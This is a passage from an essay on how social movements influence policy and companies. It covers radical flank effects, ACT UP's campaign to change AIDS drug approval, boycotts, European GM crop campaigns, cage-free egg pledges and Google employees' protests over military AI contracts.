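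The broadest of these is William Gamson's sample of 53 American challenger groups between 1800 and 1945. Chenoweth and Schock report that less militant organisations in the sample were no more likely to succeed when more militant ones were pursuing the same interests.

A case from Texas shows how moderates can still benefit. From the late 1950s until the early 1970s, women's groups there campaigned for an Equal Legal Rights Amendment to the state constitution, but disagreed with one another. McCammon, Bergner and Arch (2015) argue in *Are You One of Those Women?* that this conflict helped one group get a hearing in a political system that had been largely closed to it, because the group could distance itself from another to win over politicians. Voters approved the amendment in November 1972.

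The moderates had to draw the contrast and take it to the politicians, so the radicals didn't produce this benefit alone. It is less clear how much the contrast contributed to the amendment. Congress had sent a federal Equal Rights Amendment to the states that March, so politicians across the country were already moving in the same direction. Texas is also a single case, and researchers are more likely to write about a movement's internal quarrels when the movement goes on to win.

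*The Radical Flank Revisited* (Grandy and Hiatt, 2023) examines 778 applications to run hydroelectric plants in the United States between 1987 and 2019. A federal commission grants the licences, but state regulators can delay them or add conditions to protect water quality. Grandy and Hiatt counted formal objections by environmental groups as moderate and protests by these groups as radical. About 12 per cent of applications faced both.

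The combined effect of protests and objections depended on how much freedom the state's regulators had. Together they made approval less likely where regulators had a lot of freedom, and more likely where the law left them little choice. Grandy and Hiatt suggest that regulators with discretion know the public can blame them for a decision, so they have a reason to calm things down by giving the moderates some of what they want. In their account, regulators without discretion can blame the legislators who wrote the law, and elected politicians find it easy to dismiss everyone involved as an extremist.

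The researchers measured discretion indirectly, by counting state laws that protect private property from regulation. States with many such laws may just be more hostile to environmentalists. The researchers tried to allow for this by controlling for which party held power and how the state's members of Congress voted on the environment. Eventually, 88 per cent of the applications succeeded, so activists probably won delays more often than refusals.

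If the pattern holds elsewhere, the same protest could help an AI reporting rule at one stage and harm it at another. While the Commerce Department was still deciding which models Moran's bill covers, its officials could accommodate a moderate group. Once the guidelines were fixed, officials who only apply them would have less to offer that group, and protests might only give the rule's opponents something to cite against it.

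### When each effect is likelier

Contrast seems to work only when people can tell the groups apart. The experiments gave the groups different names and separate descriptions, the moderates in Texas distanced themselves from the radicals, and Friends of the Earth was already decades old when Just Stop Oil was founded. Contamination is more likely when the groups share a name, leaders or a past, or when opponents manage to link them. Grandy and Hiatt cite the American anti-abortion movement as an example. After radicals burned down clinics, politicians used the violence to discredit moderate groups as well.

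The size of the radical group may also matter. *Strength in Weakness* argues that weak radical groups make moderates look reasonable, while strong ones damage the movement's credibility and confuse its message. This is plausible because a large radical group can come to represent the movement, and the public then has no reason to treat it as an exception. It would also help explain why a little-known group in an experiment does no harm to moderate groups, while a well-known armed organisation might.

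Severity probably matters too, but the evidence is less clear than activists on either side tend to claim. In the experiments, the fictional radicals who helped moderates threw stones and injured a guard, so violence by radicals does not always hurt moderates. But readers spent only a few minutes reading about those radicals and were not asked to march with them. Over a long campaign, violence can also scare away supporters and lead to arrests, and a survey taken ten minutes after people read a news story can't measure either effect.

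Moderates who want to benefit from contrast with radicals have to give up some bargaining power. To distance herself from the blockaders, the engineer should avoid meeting them and perhaps criticise them in public. But the more convincingly she does this, the less people will believe that she can call off the blockade, which, according to the cost theory, is the most valuable thing she could offer.

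## How can insiders and outsiders work together? The case of AIDS drugs

American AIDS activists avoided this trade-off for a few years, because some of them both protested outside government buildings and negotiated with the officials inside. Between 1987 and the mid-1990s, they helped change how the United States tests and approves drugs for deadly diseases. *Impure Science* (Epstein, 1996), the main study of the movement, uses interviews with activists, researchers and officials to trace how they did it.

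### From the street to the meeting room

In early 1987 only one drug, AZT, had slowed AIDS in a controlled trial. When researchers stopped that trial, 19 of the 137 patients taking a placebo had died, compared with 1 of the 145 taking AZT. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies can sell a drug, approved AZT that March. But many patients couldn't tolerate it, and tests of alternatives were running late. Anthony Fauci, who led the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), had promised to have 1,000 people in trials by the start of the year, but by April there were only 350.

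That year the playwright Larry Kramer and others in New York founded the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power, or ACT UP. Chapters followed in other cities. Each ran its own affairs, and most had no formal leaders. Many members were educated enough to argue with officials. In a survey of 413 New York members, 35 per cent had done some postgraduate study. The group was 80 per cent male and 78 per cent white, which mattered later.

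ACT UP's first national target was the FDA. Before the protest, members wrote a handbook explaining how drug approval worked and what should change, so that ordinary picketers could answer questions. They wanted patients to be able to get a drug once early trials had shown it to be safe and there was reason to think it worked. They wanted researchers to stop giving placebos to people with AIDS, and to open trials to women, people of colour and drug users. They also wanted insurers to pay for experimental treatment.

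On 11 October 1988 the protesters surrounded the agency's headquarters in Rockville, Maryland. The ACT UP Oral History Project's *Seize Control of the FDA* puts their number at about 1,500. According to WETA's *In 1988, ACT UP Demonstrators Occupied the FDA Headquarters to Demand Action* (2025), the organisers had given journalists press kits in advance, and protesters held placards naming their home states so that reporters could find someone local to interview. Police arrested nearly 175 people.

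Two weeks later a much smaller group met FDA officials. David Barr, a lawyer who took part, told Epstein that the group had chosen a handful of issues beforehand to suit those officials, and agreed which came first, rather than trying to go through every demand.

By then the FDA had announced a rule promising faster approval of drugs for AIDS and other life-threatening illnesses. The announcement came about a week after the protest, but the agency is unlikely to have drafted the rule in that time, so the timing doesn't show that the protest was decisive. The FDA had also been loosening its policies since March 1987, when it announced a plan to give dying patients some access to unapproved drugs. In July 1988 it began letting patients import small quantities of such drugs for their own use.

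Conservatives had also wanted a weaker FDA for years. The Heritage Foundation's *Red Tape for the Dying*, which came out six months before the protest, cited an economist's estimate that drug innovation had fallen by more than half after Congress tightened the law in 1962. The activists gave this cause sympathetic new supporters. They also made things awkward for liberals such as Henry Waxman, a congressman who favoured strict drug rules but had constituents with AIDS who wanted the rules relaxed. The protest probably hastened a change that powerful people already favoured.

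### A bargain over trials

The FDA could approve only drugs that had been tested, so activists turned to NIAID and the design of trials. Mark Harrington, a scriptwriter who had studied German critical theory, stayed up one night listing the scientific and bureaucratic words he needed to understand, and his list grew into a fifty-page glossary for ACT UP members. Iris Long, a pharmaceutical chemist, taught new recruits. Brenda Lein, who wore a Mohawk and seven earrings in one ear to meetings, found that researchers took her seriously, if reluctantly, once she showed she understood the subject.

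Some activists ran trials themselves. In May 1987 a group asked Fauci to recommend inhaled pentamidine, a drug that might prevent the pneumonia that killed many people with AIDS. He refused because there was no good evidence that it worked. Patients and community doctors in New York and San Francisco then tested it in ordinary practices, while NIAID took until June 1988 to start recruiting for its own trials. In 1989 the FDA approved the treatment, the first time it had approved a drug based only on community research. Expertise seems to have mattered much more than protest in this case.

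A harder dispute was about access to drugs while trials were still running. Ellen Cooper, who led the FDA's antiviral division, argued that if experimental drugs were widely available, trials would slow or stop, and future patients would suffer. Martin Delaney, who ran the San Francisco group Project Inform, replied that the restrictions were already ruining the trials. Patients who feared getting a placebo pooled their pills, opened capsules to taste them, or secretly took other drugs.

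Drug sharing makes a drug's benefit harder to detect. Suppose 20 in every 100 patients die on a placebo and 10 in every 100 on a new drug. If 40 of the 100 people in the placebo group secretly take the drug, deaths in that group fall to 16: 12 among the 60 who take only the placebo and 4 among the other 40. The difference between the groups shrinks from 10 deaths to 6, and researchers would need about two and a half times as many patients to detect it. Delaney may have exaggerated the problem, though. Paul Volberding, who led one of the large AZT trials, said that blood tests found very little drug sharing.

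Jim Eigo and other ACT UP members in New York proposed a solution called parallel track. Under this plan, patients who could not or would not join a drug's trial could get the drug free while the trial tested whether it worked. Kramer, who had called Fauci "an incompetent idiot" in print, met him at the international AIDS conference in Montreal in June 1989. Fauci backed the plan publicly that month, saying of patients that there was no need "to hold a gun to their heads" to get them into trials.

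The activists' expertise produced the plan, and their protests had helped make them people Fauci needed to deal with. He also had his own reason to agree, because he was struggling to fill his trials. In *Dr. Anthony Fauci Shares Insights on His Career and Leadership*, he recalls that the old rigid approach had worked well for other diseases but was "ill-suited" to HIV, and that the activists knew it. The programme still depended on companies being willing to give drugs away. According to *Ethics of Clinical Science in a Public Health Emergency*, the policy also excluded anyone eligible for a trial, so it gave patients less choice than Eigo's group had proposed.

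Activists found other allies among government statisticians. Susan Ellenberg, NIAID's chief statistician for AIDS trials, was almost afraid to approach the ACT UP members who were handing out their research proposals in Montreal, but she found many of the ideas sensible. She invited activists to join a working group. One problem they discussed was that researchers excluded too many people from trials. At one New York site, staff had screened 150 people with AIDS for one trial and found only 3 eligible. Activists objected because sick people couldn't get in, while the statisticians worried that results from such unusual patients wouldn't apply to other patients.

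In October 1990 two articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, one of them by several prominent statisticians, called for broader entry rules for trials. Cancer researchers already followed many of these practices, so the activists mainly strengthened one side of an existing professional argument. The activists changed their minds too. Eigo, who had seen no need for placebos, came to accept them in short trials that could answer an important question quickly.

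### Seats on the committees

NIAID's trial network, the AIDS Clinical Trials Group, chose which drugs to study in closed meetings dominated by the researchers who ran the trials. Fauci was willing to let activists attend, but many of the researchers were not. In late 1989 members of ACT UP's Treatment and Data Committee turned up at a meeting uninvited. The network offered to set up a separate advisory group, which the activists considered a token gesture. On 21 May 1990 about 1,000 people demonstrated at the National Institutes of Health, NIAID's parent agency, and occupied the office of the network's head. Police arrested 82 of them. Peter Staley, one of the organisers, had suggested warning Fauci over dinner beforehand so that the protest wouldn't damage their working relationship.

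Fauci then opened all the network's meetings and gave 22 community representatives a regular committee seat each. Of the activists' gains, this one probably owed the most to pressure, since the researchers had resisted it and stood to lose some control over which studies got money. But Fauci also thought the activists would be useful. He wanted to know which trials patients would agree to join, and he told the 1990 AIDS conference that some activists knew more about trials than many scientists could imagine. Eigo (2020) likewise writes in *Ten Principles for a Healthcare Activism Aimed at Policy Change* that activists embarrassed the medical establishment into addressing them and also convinced it that it needed them.

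### Approval on weaker evidence

Large AIDS trials took years because researchers had to wait until enough patients had died or become seriously ill. Activists, particularly in San Francisco, wanted the FDA to accept a surrogate marker, a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. The leading candidate was the number of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV depletes. Under the activists' proposal, a company could start selling a drug that improved this count, but would have to run further trials. If those failed, the FDA would withdraw the drug.

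In 1991 the FDA approved the drug ddI, partly on this kind of evidence, after its advisers voted 5 to 2 in favour. In April 1992 its commissioner, David Kessler, made the procedure official under the name accelerated approval. Two months later the agency used it to approve another drug, ddC, for use with AZT.

Many powerful people wanted this reform. Vice President Dan Quayle's council on deregulation supported it, Fauci favoured using CD4 counts, and companies could charge for a drug under accelerated approval instead of giving it away. Activists supplied much of the proposal and argued for it before the FDA's advisers. Patients also put pressure on the FDA by buying ddC from underground laboratories. The head of one New York buyers' club estimated that as many as 10,000 people were taking the drug by late 1991. The FDA mostly tolerated this, which was becoming embarrassing.

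Later trials gave mixed evidence about whether the marker was reliable. In 1992 the first completed ddI trial suggested that CD4 counts had correctly predicted a benefit to patients. But in 1993 Concorde, a European trial of AZT in 1,749 infected people without symptoms, found that early treatment raised CD4 counts without helping people live longer. After three years 92 per cent of those treated immediately were alive, compared with 93 per cent of those who waited. Two months later researchers presented a trial in which 39 per cent of patients on both AZT and ddC had died or become seriously ill, compared with 42 per cent on AZT alone and 43 per cent on ddC alone. The difference could have been chance.

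By 1994 some activists who had campaigned for faster approval had doubts about it. The Treatment Action Group (TAG), founded by former ACT UP members in New York, argued that the rule encouraged companies to produce more drugs as mediocre as AZT, and that some companies were avoiding the follow-up trials. TAG member Spencer Cox complained that patients paid huge sums, suffered the side effects and then had to take the company's word that a drug worked. Project Inform defended the rule on behalf of patients who had run out of options. More than forty activist groups presented their views to the FDA's advisers that September, and Kessler kept the rule.

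TAG wanted companies to test the next class of drugs, protease inhibitors, in trials of up to 5,000 people. Between late 1995 and early 1996 the FDA approved three of these drugs, one of them only 42 days after the company applied. They were much better than earlier drugs, which strengthened the case for speed. But ritonavir, one of the three, won full approval after a trial of 1,090 patients in which 4.8 per cent of those on the drug died, compared with 8.4 per cent of those on a placebo. Researchers can therefore show fairly quickly that a drug works, even when they count deaths, if it works well enough.

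Scholars differ in how much of this they credit to activists. *Fighting an Epidemic in Political Context* says that ACT UP's confrontations with officials won changes that sped up drug approval by two or more years. In *AIDS Activists, FDA Regulation, and the Amendment of America's Drug Constitution*, the legal historian Lewis Grossman concludes that federal regulation of medical products would now be very different without the activists. But in *FDA and the Rise of the Empowered Patient*, he writes that the extent of patients' impact on the agency's decisions "remains unclear". Many conservatives and companies also wanted faster approval, so some version of it would probably have come anyway. The committee seats and changes to trial design are easier to credit to the movement.

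### The split

TAG grew out of a dispute over who benefited from inside access. NIAID officials routinely met with members of the Treatment and Data Committee, who were mostly men. Women in ACT UP wanted more women in trials and a definition of AIDS that included women's symptoms, but they had to stage a sit-in to get a single meeting. They eventually pressured NIAID into holding a national conference on women and HIV in December 1990. As it ended, three of the women ran into committee members in the hotel lobby who were on their way to a social event with the same NIAID officials.

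Some of the women proposed that ACT UP stop meeting government officials for six months. Critics of the committee thought that well-connected white men were using the whole movement's strength to pursue new drugs, while neglecting the cost of health care and other problems that mattered more to women, minorities and poor people. Committee members thought they were saving lives. Harrington recalled his disbelief that part of ACT UP objected to access that the group had demanded for years. In 1992 the core of the committee left to form TAG, a smaller and more exclusive organisation. Barr said it had become too hard to run a democracy with 900 people in the room.

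Neither side was always right. Some of the women denounced a planned trial of AZT in pregnant women as unethical, partly because it seemed to put fetuses before mothers. The trial went ahead, and in 1994 it showed that AZT reduced the share of babies born with HIV from more than a quarter to 8 per cent. Many of the activists who worked with officials, meanwhile, had placed their hopes in combining AZT with ddC.

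The critics feared co-optation, in which an institution gives its opponents posts or symbolic gains, so that their pressure fades while policy changes little. The classic account is Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), a study of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal development agency. He argued that organisations protect themselves by bringing potential opponents into their decision making. Some of these opponents get only the appearance of power, but others get a real share of it and change the organisation. The local farming interests that the TVA brought in, for example, pushed its policies towards what they wanted.

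Robert Michels had described a related danger in *Political Parties* (1911), which he based largely on the German Social Democrats. He argued that large organisations come to depend on leaders with specialised skills, who then grow apart from the members and become more cautious.

Fauci wanted activists to tone down their rhetoric in return for the committee seats. But the activists gained more than symbolic concessions, and they kept criticising him. In 1992 TAG published a long critique of federal AIDS research, which Senator Edward Kennedy used as the basis for an amendment strengthening the office that coordinated the research. This looks different from the co-optation that some scholars think weakened the nuclear freeze campaign.

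Michels's argument fits better. At Treatment and Data meetings around 1990, experienced members exchanged acronyms while 20 or 30 others sat mostly silent at the back. Activists who promoted alternative medicine found that leading treatment activists now kept them out of the discussion. Garance Franke-Ruta, who had joined ACT UP at 17 and later joined TAG, thought that the more activists learned about what was possible, the less they felt able to ask for. That could have happened without officials manipulating anyone. Activists may also have asked for less because they had learned that some earlier demands were mistaken.

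### Activists who start on the inside

The AIDS activists began outside government and won seats within it, whereas many of the feminists in Banaszak's study already worked for the federal government when the women's movement revived in the 1960s. Some of them helped found the movement's organisations. Sonia Pressman, a lawyer at the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, later recalled meeting other activists privately at night, telling them what the commission was failing to do, and helping them write complaint letters to it on behalf of the National Organization for Women. Her information made the outside pressure more accurate, and the letters gave her colleagues a reason to act that didn't appear to come from her.

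Santoro and McGuire studied institutional activists' role in policies on affirmative action and on equal pay for comparable jobs. They concluded that these activists can influence policy themselves and don't just respond to outside pressure.

Fauci and Ellenberg were closer to what Banaszak calls allies, since they helped where the movement's aims overlapped with their own professional ones. David Byar, a government statistician who died of AIDS in 1991, is harder to classify. He patiently taught activists the logic of clinical trials and supported many of their reforms. But he also told them that placebos were sometimes in patients' interests, contrary to what their placards said. Such advice may have made the activists more credible by helping them drop demands they could not defend to scientists.

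### What made cooperation possible

The activists did best when they asked a particular official for something that official could grant. Fauci, for example, already had the power to start parallel track without Congress. Broader requests were less successful. In the mid-1990s a presidential task force that included activists tried to speed up drug development as a whole, but it had disbanded by early 1996 without removing the main obstacles. One member observed that very few of the problems could be solved by executive order.

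The activists also had expertise that officials lacked. They knew which trials patients would join and which rules patients would break, though they would never know as much virology as the researchers. When TAG turned to basic laboratory research in 1992, its members admitted that they couldn't claim the same authority there.

Activists' knowledge was of little use unless they could reach someone willing to listen. At NIAID they could reach Fauci, who was open to them. This fits the claim in political mediation theory that movements do best where officials expect to benefit from helping them. The women who had no such contact had to spend much of their energy getting a meeting.

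Finally, officials had to believe that cooperating would make their lives easier. Protesters could embarrass them, but patients had more leverage than protesters usually do, because researchers couldn't finish a trial if patients refused to enrol or ignored its rules. In Luders's terms, the disruption cost was high, and the concession cost was often low because treating participants better could also produce better data.

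The case is weaker evidence that negotiators must be able to call off protests. ACT UP's chapters were independent, so nobody could promise that all of them would stop, but Fauci still made concessions. The ability to escalate seems to have mattered more. Epstein attributes much of the treatment activists' success to convincing researchers that they could bring hundreds or thousands of angry people into the streets. By the mid-1990s Harrington thought it would be stupid to hold a large demonstration when a couple of phone calls got the same result. He may have been right, but the officials who took those calls had already seen what ACT UP could do, and they might not have taken calls from a new group.

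## How do campaigns move companies?

ACT UP pressured companies as well as officials. On 14 September 1989 a few members slipped into the New York Stock Exchange, chained themselves to a balcony and unrolled a banner telling traders to sell shares in Wellcome, whose American subsidiary made AZT. Four days later, without a new law or an election, the subsidiary cut the drug's price by 20 per cent. Members of Congress had also been attacking the price, and new trial results meant that many more people would soon be taking AZT, so the company may have been ready to cut it anyway.

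Researchers use the term "private politics" for campaigns that target companies directly. In *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy*, Baron and Diermeier (2005) observed that activist groups were increasingly choosing private politics over public politics. They modelled a campaign as a demand, with a promised reward if the company agrees and a threat of harm if it refuses. The reward may just be that the campaign ends.

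An executive needs customers to keep buying, suppliers to keep delivering, staff to keep working and investors to hold on to their shares, and even a small minority of these people can matter a great deal. A shop that loses 5 per cent of its customers may lose most of its profit, whereas a senator can ignore 5 per cent of her voters if the rest are happy. But a company's promise binds only that company, and usually no law makes it keep its word, so campaigners have to check that it does and be ready to campaign again.

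### What a boycott threatens

In 1991 the American restaurant chain Cracker Barrel adopted a policy of dismissing gay and lesbian employees, and activists called a national boycott. Sales held steady, but within a month the company's shares had fallen 26 per cent below their expected return. The company soon withdrew the policy but didn't formally ban such discrimination until 2002, after most of its shareholders' votes had backed a ban. A company's share price can fall for many reasons, but the case shows how a boycott can hurt a company that keeps its customers.

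Brayden King, who co-wrote the studies of suffrage bills and congressional hearings, has also done much of the research on boycotts. *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King 2008) examined boycotts reported in major American newspapers between 1990 and 2005. Of the 144 companies in the sample, 53 conceded, according to NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think*. Companies were more likely to concede when the boycott got a lot of press attention, and attention had a larger effect if the company's reputation had recently declined. King adapted the political mediation model from Amenta's work on governments. A company with a damaged reputation is like a politician who might lose the next election, since both are vulnerable to more bad news.

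The 37 per cent success rate is probably too high for boycotts in general, because King's sample left out those that newspapers ignored. In a later study of 210 boycotts, described by Kellogg Insight, about 22 per cent ended in a concession. The effect of press attention is also hard to isolate, because reporters may write more about boycotts that already look likely to win.

King said in Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?* in 2017 that the typical boycott has little effect on sales, because shoppers buy out of habit and the people boycotting may never have been customers. His example was the animal rights group PETA boycotting KFC. He contrasts this with the boycotts of the civil rights movement, which he thinks worked by directly reducing profits, according to the Kellogg School of Management. Downtown merchants in Birmingham lost trade, whereas a modern brand may concede mainly to stop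 the bad publicity. King also suspected that boycotts were becoming less effective as they became more common, because a company can often wait for the press to move on to the next one.

Boycotts may also affect a company's own efforts to influence policy. *Blacklisted Benefactors* found that boycotted companies gave significantly less to political campaigns, and that politicians refunded a larger share of their contributions. Since donors get meetings more easily, a boycott might reduce a company's access to legislators even if the company never concedes.

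Activists can also gain influence inside companies. PETA held shares in more than 80 companies in 2010, which let it propose resolutions to other shareholders. Between 1993 and 2009, the proportion of companies with a committee on social responsibility rose from about 13 to 28 per cent, according to Kellogg Insight. Such a committee gives campaigners somebody to negotiate with, though a company can also set one up to look responsive while changing nothing.

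### Confrontational and cooperative groups

A company under attack can often choose whom to deal with. The Rainforest Action Network, a confrontational environmental group, organised protests and a boycott against the office supplies chain Staples for buying from companies that destroyed forests in Indonesia. Staples chose to work with the more moderate Environmental Defense Fund, as Grandy and Hiatt recount.

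Baron, Neale and Rao (2016), in *Extending Nonmarket Strategy*, built a mathematical model of this situation and used an online experiment to estimate how people would behave in it. When the confrontational group could do more harm, firms offered the cooperative group more to avoid becoming a target.

A cooperative group can get more from a company when a confrontational group's campaign would cost that company more. Suppose a furniture chain thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a confrontational group will target it, and that agreeing a timber policy with a cooperative group would reduce this to 10 per cent. If a campaign would cost the chain $10 million, the agreement saves it $4 million on average, so it should be willing to spend up to that much on better timber. If a campaign would cost $20 million, it should be willing to spend up to $8 million, even if the cooperative group does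 nothing differently.

The experiment also included a firm that regulated itself voluntarily. Activists favoured this firm, and the confrontational group threatened it with a less aggressive campaign, so it could offer less than a firm that cared only about profit. A company can therefore protect itself by acting before anyone threatens it, and campaigners may never get credit for that.

Donors in the experiment moved money from the cooperative group to the confrontational one, because the threat helped both. Haines found the opposite in his study of the 1960s, when money flowed to moderate civil rights groups. Perhaps real donors don't think so strategically, or don't want their names attached to militants. The model leaves out much of what might go wrong, such as the public blaming the cooperative group for what the confrontational one does.

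### Companies that need a licence

Campaigners can also hurt a company through its regulator. Grandy and Hiatt's study of American hydroelectric plants found that protests and formal objections together could help or hinder a licence. It also measured how long companies waited, which was 1,695 days on average. Where state regulators had a lot of discretion, facing both protests and objections lengthened the wait by an estimated 90 per cent, or about 1,526 days. Where regulators had little discretion, facing both shortened it by 33 per cent, or about 560 days. Across all the applications, there was no clear effect.

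Grandy and Hiatt found a similar pattern when they measured discretion by the number of agencies involved, reasoning that an agency acting alone has more freedom and finds it harder to shift blame. But the low-discretion group contained only 187 applications. If about 12 per cent of those faced both tactics, as in the full sample, the surprising result that protest helped companies rests on roughly 22 cases.

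Formal objections by environmental groups slowed approval in states where regulators had little discretion, perhaps because the law obliged regulators to consider each one. A group in such a state might do better to file objections than to protest. Even if the company gets its licence, the delay can be expensive if it has borrowed money to build the plant.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

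European campaigners against genetically modified (GM) crops pressured shops and governments. The first large shipments of GM soya reached Europe in late 1996, a few months after the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef. Many consumers no longer trusted official assurances about food. The new crops tolerated weedkillers or resisted insects, which helped farmers but gave shoppers no obvious benefit.

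Shoppers had not always objected to GM food, and a clearly labelled GM tomato purée had sold well in two British supermarket chains since early 1996. But in March 1998 Iceland, a British frozen-food chain, announced that it would remove GM ingredients from its own-brand products. Larger rivals such as Sainsbury's and Tesco followed in 1999, as did the British businesses of Unilever and Nestlé. In Luders's terms, the concession cost was low, because most shops could switch ingredients without losing customers. Once one chain had switched, the others risked looking careless if they didn't. The chains then demanded non-GM ingredients from suppliers that might have ignored a request from Greenpeace.

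The European Union stopped approving new GM crops in October 1998. In June 1999 five governments announced that they would block approvals until there were stricter rules on labelling and tracing GM products. This de facto moratorium lasted until May 2004, when the European Commission approved a type of insect-resistant sweetcorn for sale as food.

Most of the large supermarket chains acted after approvals had stalled, though people often describe them as moving before governments did. Iceland did move first. Shops and ministers were probably responding to the same campaign and public mood, and each made it easier for the other to act. Ministers upset fewer companies, for example, when they blocked a crop that no supermarket wanted to sell.

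The moratorium probably did little to make food safer. A 2016 review by the US National Academies of Sciences found no evidence that the GM crops on sale were riskier to eat than conventional ones, though nobody could have been as confident in 1998. But the delay gave officials time to write rules on tracing and monitoring, and scientists time to study effects on wildlife. British trials, run while companies had agreed not to plant GM crops commercially, showed in 2003 that fields of weedkiller-tolerant beet and oilseed rape supported fewer weeds and insects than conventional fields, while GM maize fields supported more. A pause is easier to defend when researchers use it to run studies like these.

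A 2003 study for the European Commission found that applications for GM field trials had fallen by about three-quarters since 1998, and that 39 per cent of responding companies and institutes had cancelled GM research projects. Legal uncertainty and doubts about whether anyone would buy the products both contributed, so ending the moratorium alone would not have brought the research back. Farmers in the EU still grow only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize approved in 1998. The campaign was much less successful where shoppers couldn't see the ingredient on a label, and the EU imports large amounts of GM soya for animal feed.

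The rules also came to cover newer techniques than the ones campaigners had feared. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the 2001 GM law covered gene editing, which can make small changes to a plant's own DNA. According to the European Commission, the EU adopted separate rules for gene-edited plants on 17 June 2026. These entered into force on 16 July 2026, but the Commission still has to write the detailed requirements, and gene-edited plants remain under the old GM rules until the new ones apply on 17 July 2028.

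According to the European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026), the law will treat plants much like conventional ones if they have a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Plants with more complex changes still need a risk assessment and authorisation. Parliament insisted that plants engineered to tolerate weedkillers or produce insecticides could not qualify for the easier category, so the objections of the 1990s still shape the law. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) notes that gene-edited farm animals and microorganisms still have no equivalent route to approval.

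A coalition of 30 food and farming organisations welcomed the change, according to ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026). EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) reports opponents' complaint that Parliament had failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders. Loosening the rules for even the simplest gene edits took eight years from the court's ruling, which suggests that a restriction won in a burst of public alarm can be hard to adjust when the evidence changes.

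### Cage-free eggs

Farm animal welfare groups have mostly asked companies for promises. Campaigners typically write to a restaurant chain or food manufacturer, ask it to stop buying eggs from caged hens by a certain year, and protest publicly if it refuses. The Open Wing Alliance, an international coalition that coordinates much of this work, had counted nearly 2,600 cage-free pledges worldwide by May 2024, according to The Baja Post's *New Data Shows 89% of Cage-Free Egg Commitments Are Fulfilled* (2024).

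Companies have kept most of the cage-free egg pledges that have come due, even though a pledge with a deadline ten years away requires little of a company on the day it signs. *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%* (Sarfas, 2025) reports that companies had fulfilled 92 per cent of pledges with deadlines of 2024 or earlier, up from 89 per cent the year before. The figure covers 1,147 companies, according to Food Processing's *92% of Global Cage-Free Egg Commitments Fulfilled*, so about 90 had missed their deadlines.

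This rate may overstate the progress for hens. When Carley Betts shared it on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader asked why the alliance counted companies instead of eggs. Suppose nine small companies buy a million eggs each a year and one large company buys 91 million. If only the large one breaks its pledge, 90 per cent of companies have kept their pledges, but 91 per cent of the eggs still come from caged hens. The rate also leaves out pledges that were not yet due.

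The groups enforce the pledges mainly through publicity. Each year the Open Wing Alliance reports which companies have met their deadlines. In October 2025 it also ranked companies with global pledges, praising "Early Birds" and shaming "Bad Eggs" that had stalled or hidden their progress (Open Wing Alliance, 2025). The ranking works much like the original campaign, since a company that ignores it risks new protests. But the groups must keep monitoring hundreds of companies indefinitely, which government inspectors would do if the pledges were law.

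Campaigners also have to decide what counts as keeping a promise. The Open Wing Alliance (2026) announced that Lagardère Travel Retail, which runs more than 4,900 shops in airports and stations, had gone entirely cage-free. In Asia, where cage-free eggs are scarce, only 62 per cent of the company's eggs were physically cage-free, and it used credits for the rest. A company that buys a credit pays a farmer to produce cage-free eggs for somebody else but keeps using ordinary eggs itself. This can help as many hens as buying the eggs directly, if the farmer would otherwise have kept them in cages, but it's harder for an outsider to check.

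About 48 per cent of American laying hens were cage-free by May 2026, up from 10 per cent a decade earlier, according to BriefGlance's *Cage-Free Divide* (2026). Companies' pledges don't explain all of the increase. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* notes that ten American states have banned battery cages or restricted the sale of eggs from caged hens, and that the EU has banned the barest cages since 2012. Pledges and laws probably also helped each other. A company that has already paid to switch has less reason to oppose a ban, and may even want one that binds its competitors.

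### Google staff and Project Maven

Employees can put pressure on their company from inside, and they are expensive to replace if they leave. In 2018 Google was helping the US Department of Defense with Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. Thousands of staff protested, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle*. In a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, they asked Google to cancel the project and promise never to build technology for war. Several employees resigned.

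In June 2018 Google announced that it would not renew its Maven contract when it ended the following year. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. So the staff won most of what they asked for, though Google did not rule out all military work. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, and in 2024 it gave the software company Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million to expand it.

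*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Beatrice Nolan, 2026) reports that Google removed the weapons and surveillance pledge in February 2025. In April 2026 Google was negotiating to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks. *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* (The Next Web) reports that more than 580 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse. They argued that Google couldn't monitor how the military used its AI on networks cut off from the internet. The letter later reached about a thousand signatures. Google signed the agreement anyway, allowing "any lawful purpose", and told staff that it "proudly" works with the military.

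The contract includes language against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts told Fortune (Nolan) that this language does not oblige the Pentagon to respect those limits. They also thought Google would have to adjust its safety filters if the government asked.

Turner, a Google researcher, tried hard to influence the deal from inside the company. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he describes writing a framework of limits for government contracts, having lunch with Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and eventually messaging the chief executive. By his account, nobody evaluated the framework, and Google quietly signed the deal.

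By 2026, Google's employees had less leverage than in 2018, when their rebellion threatened to cost the company staff it could not easily replace, over a contract it could afford to lose. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened staff, and that Google had learned from Maven to close many of the internal mailing lists and the social network that employees used to organise. Refusing the Pentagon had also become riskier. When the AI company Anthropic rejected similar terms earlier that year, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and ordered defence contractors to stop using its products. OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon had agreed to such terms, so an engineer who objected had fewer competitors to leave for. Google's leaders may also have become more convinced that military work is right, which would have made them harder to move however strong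 the pressure.

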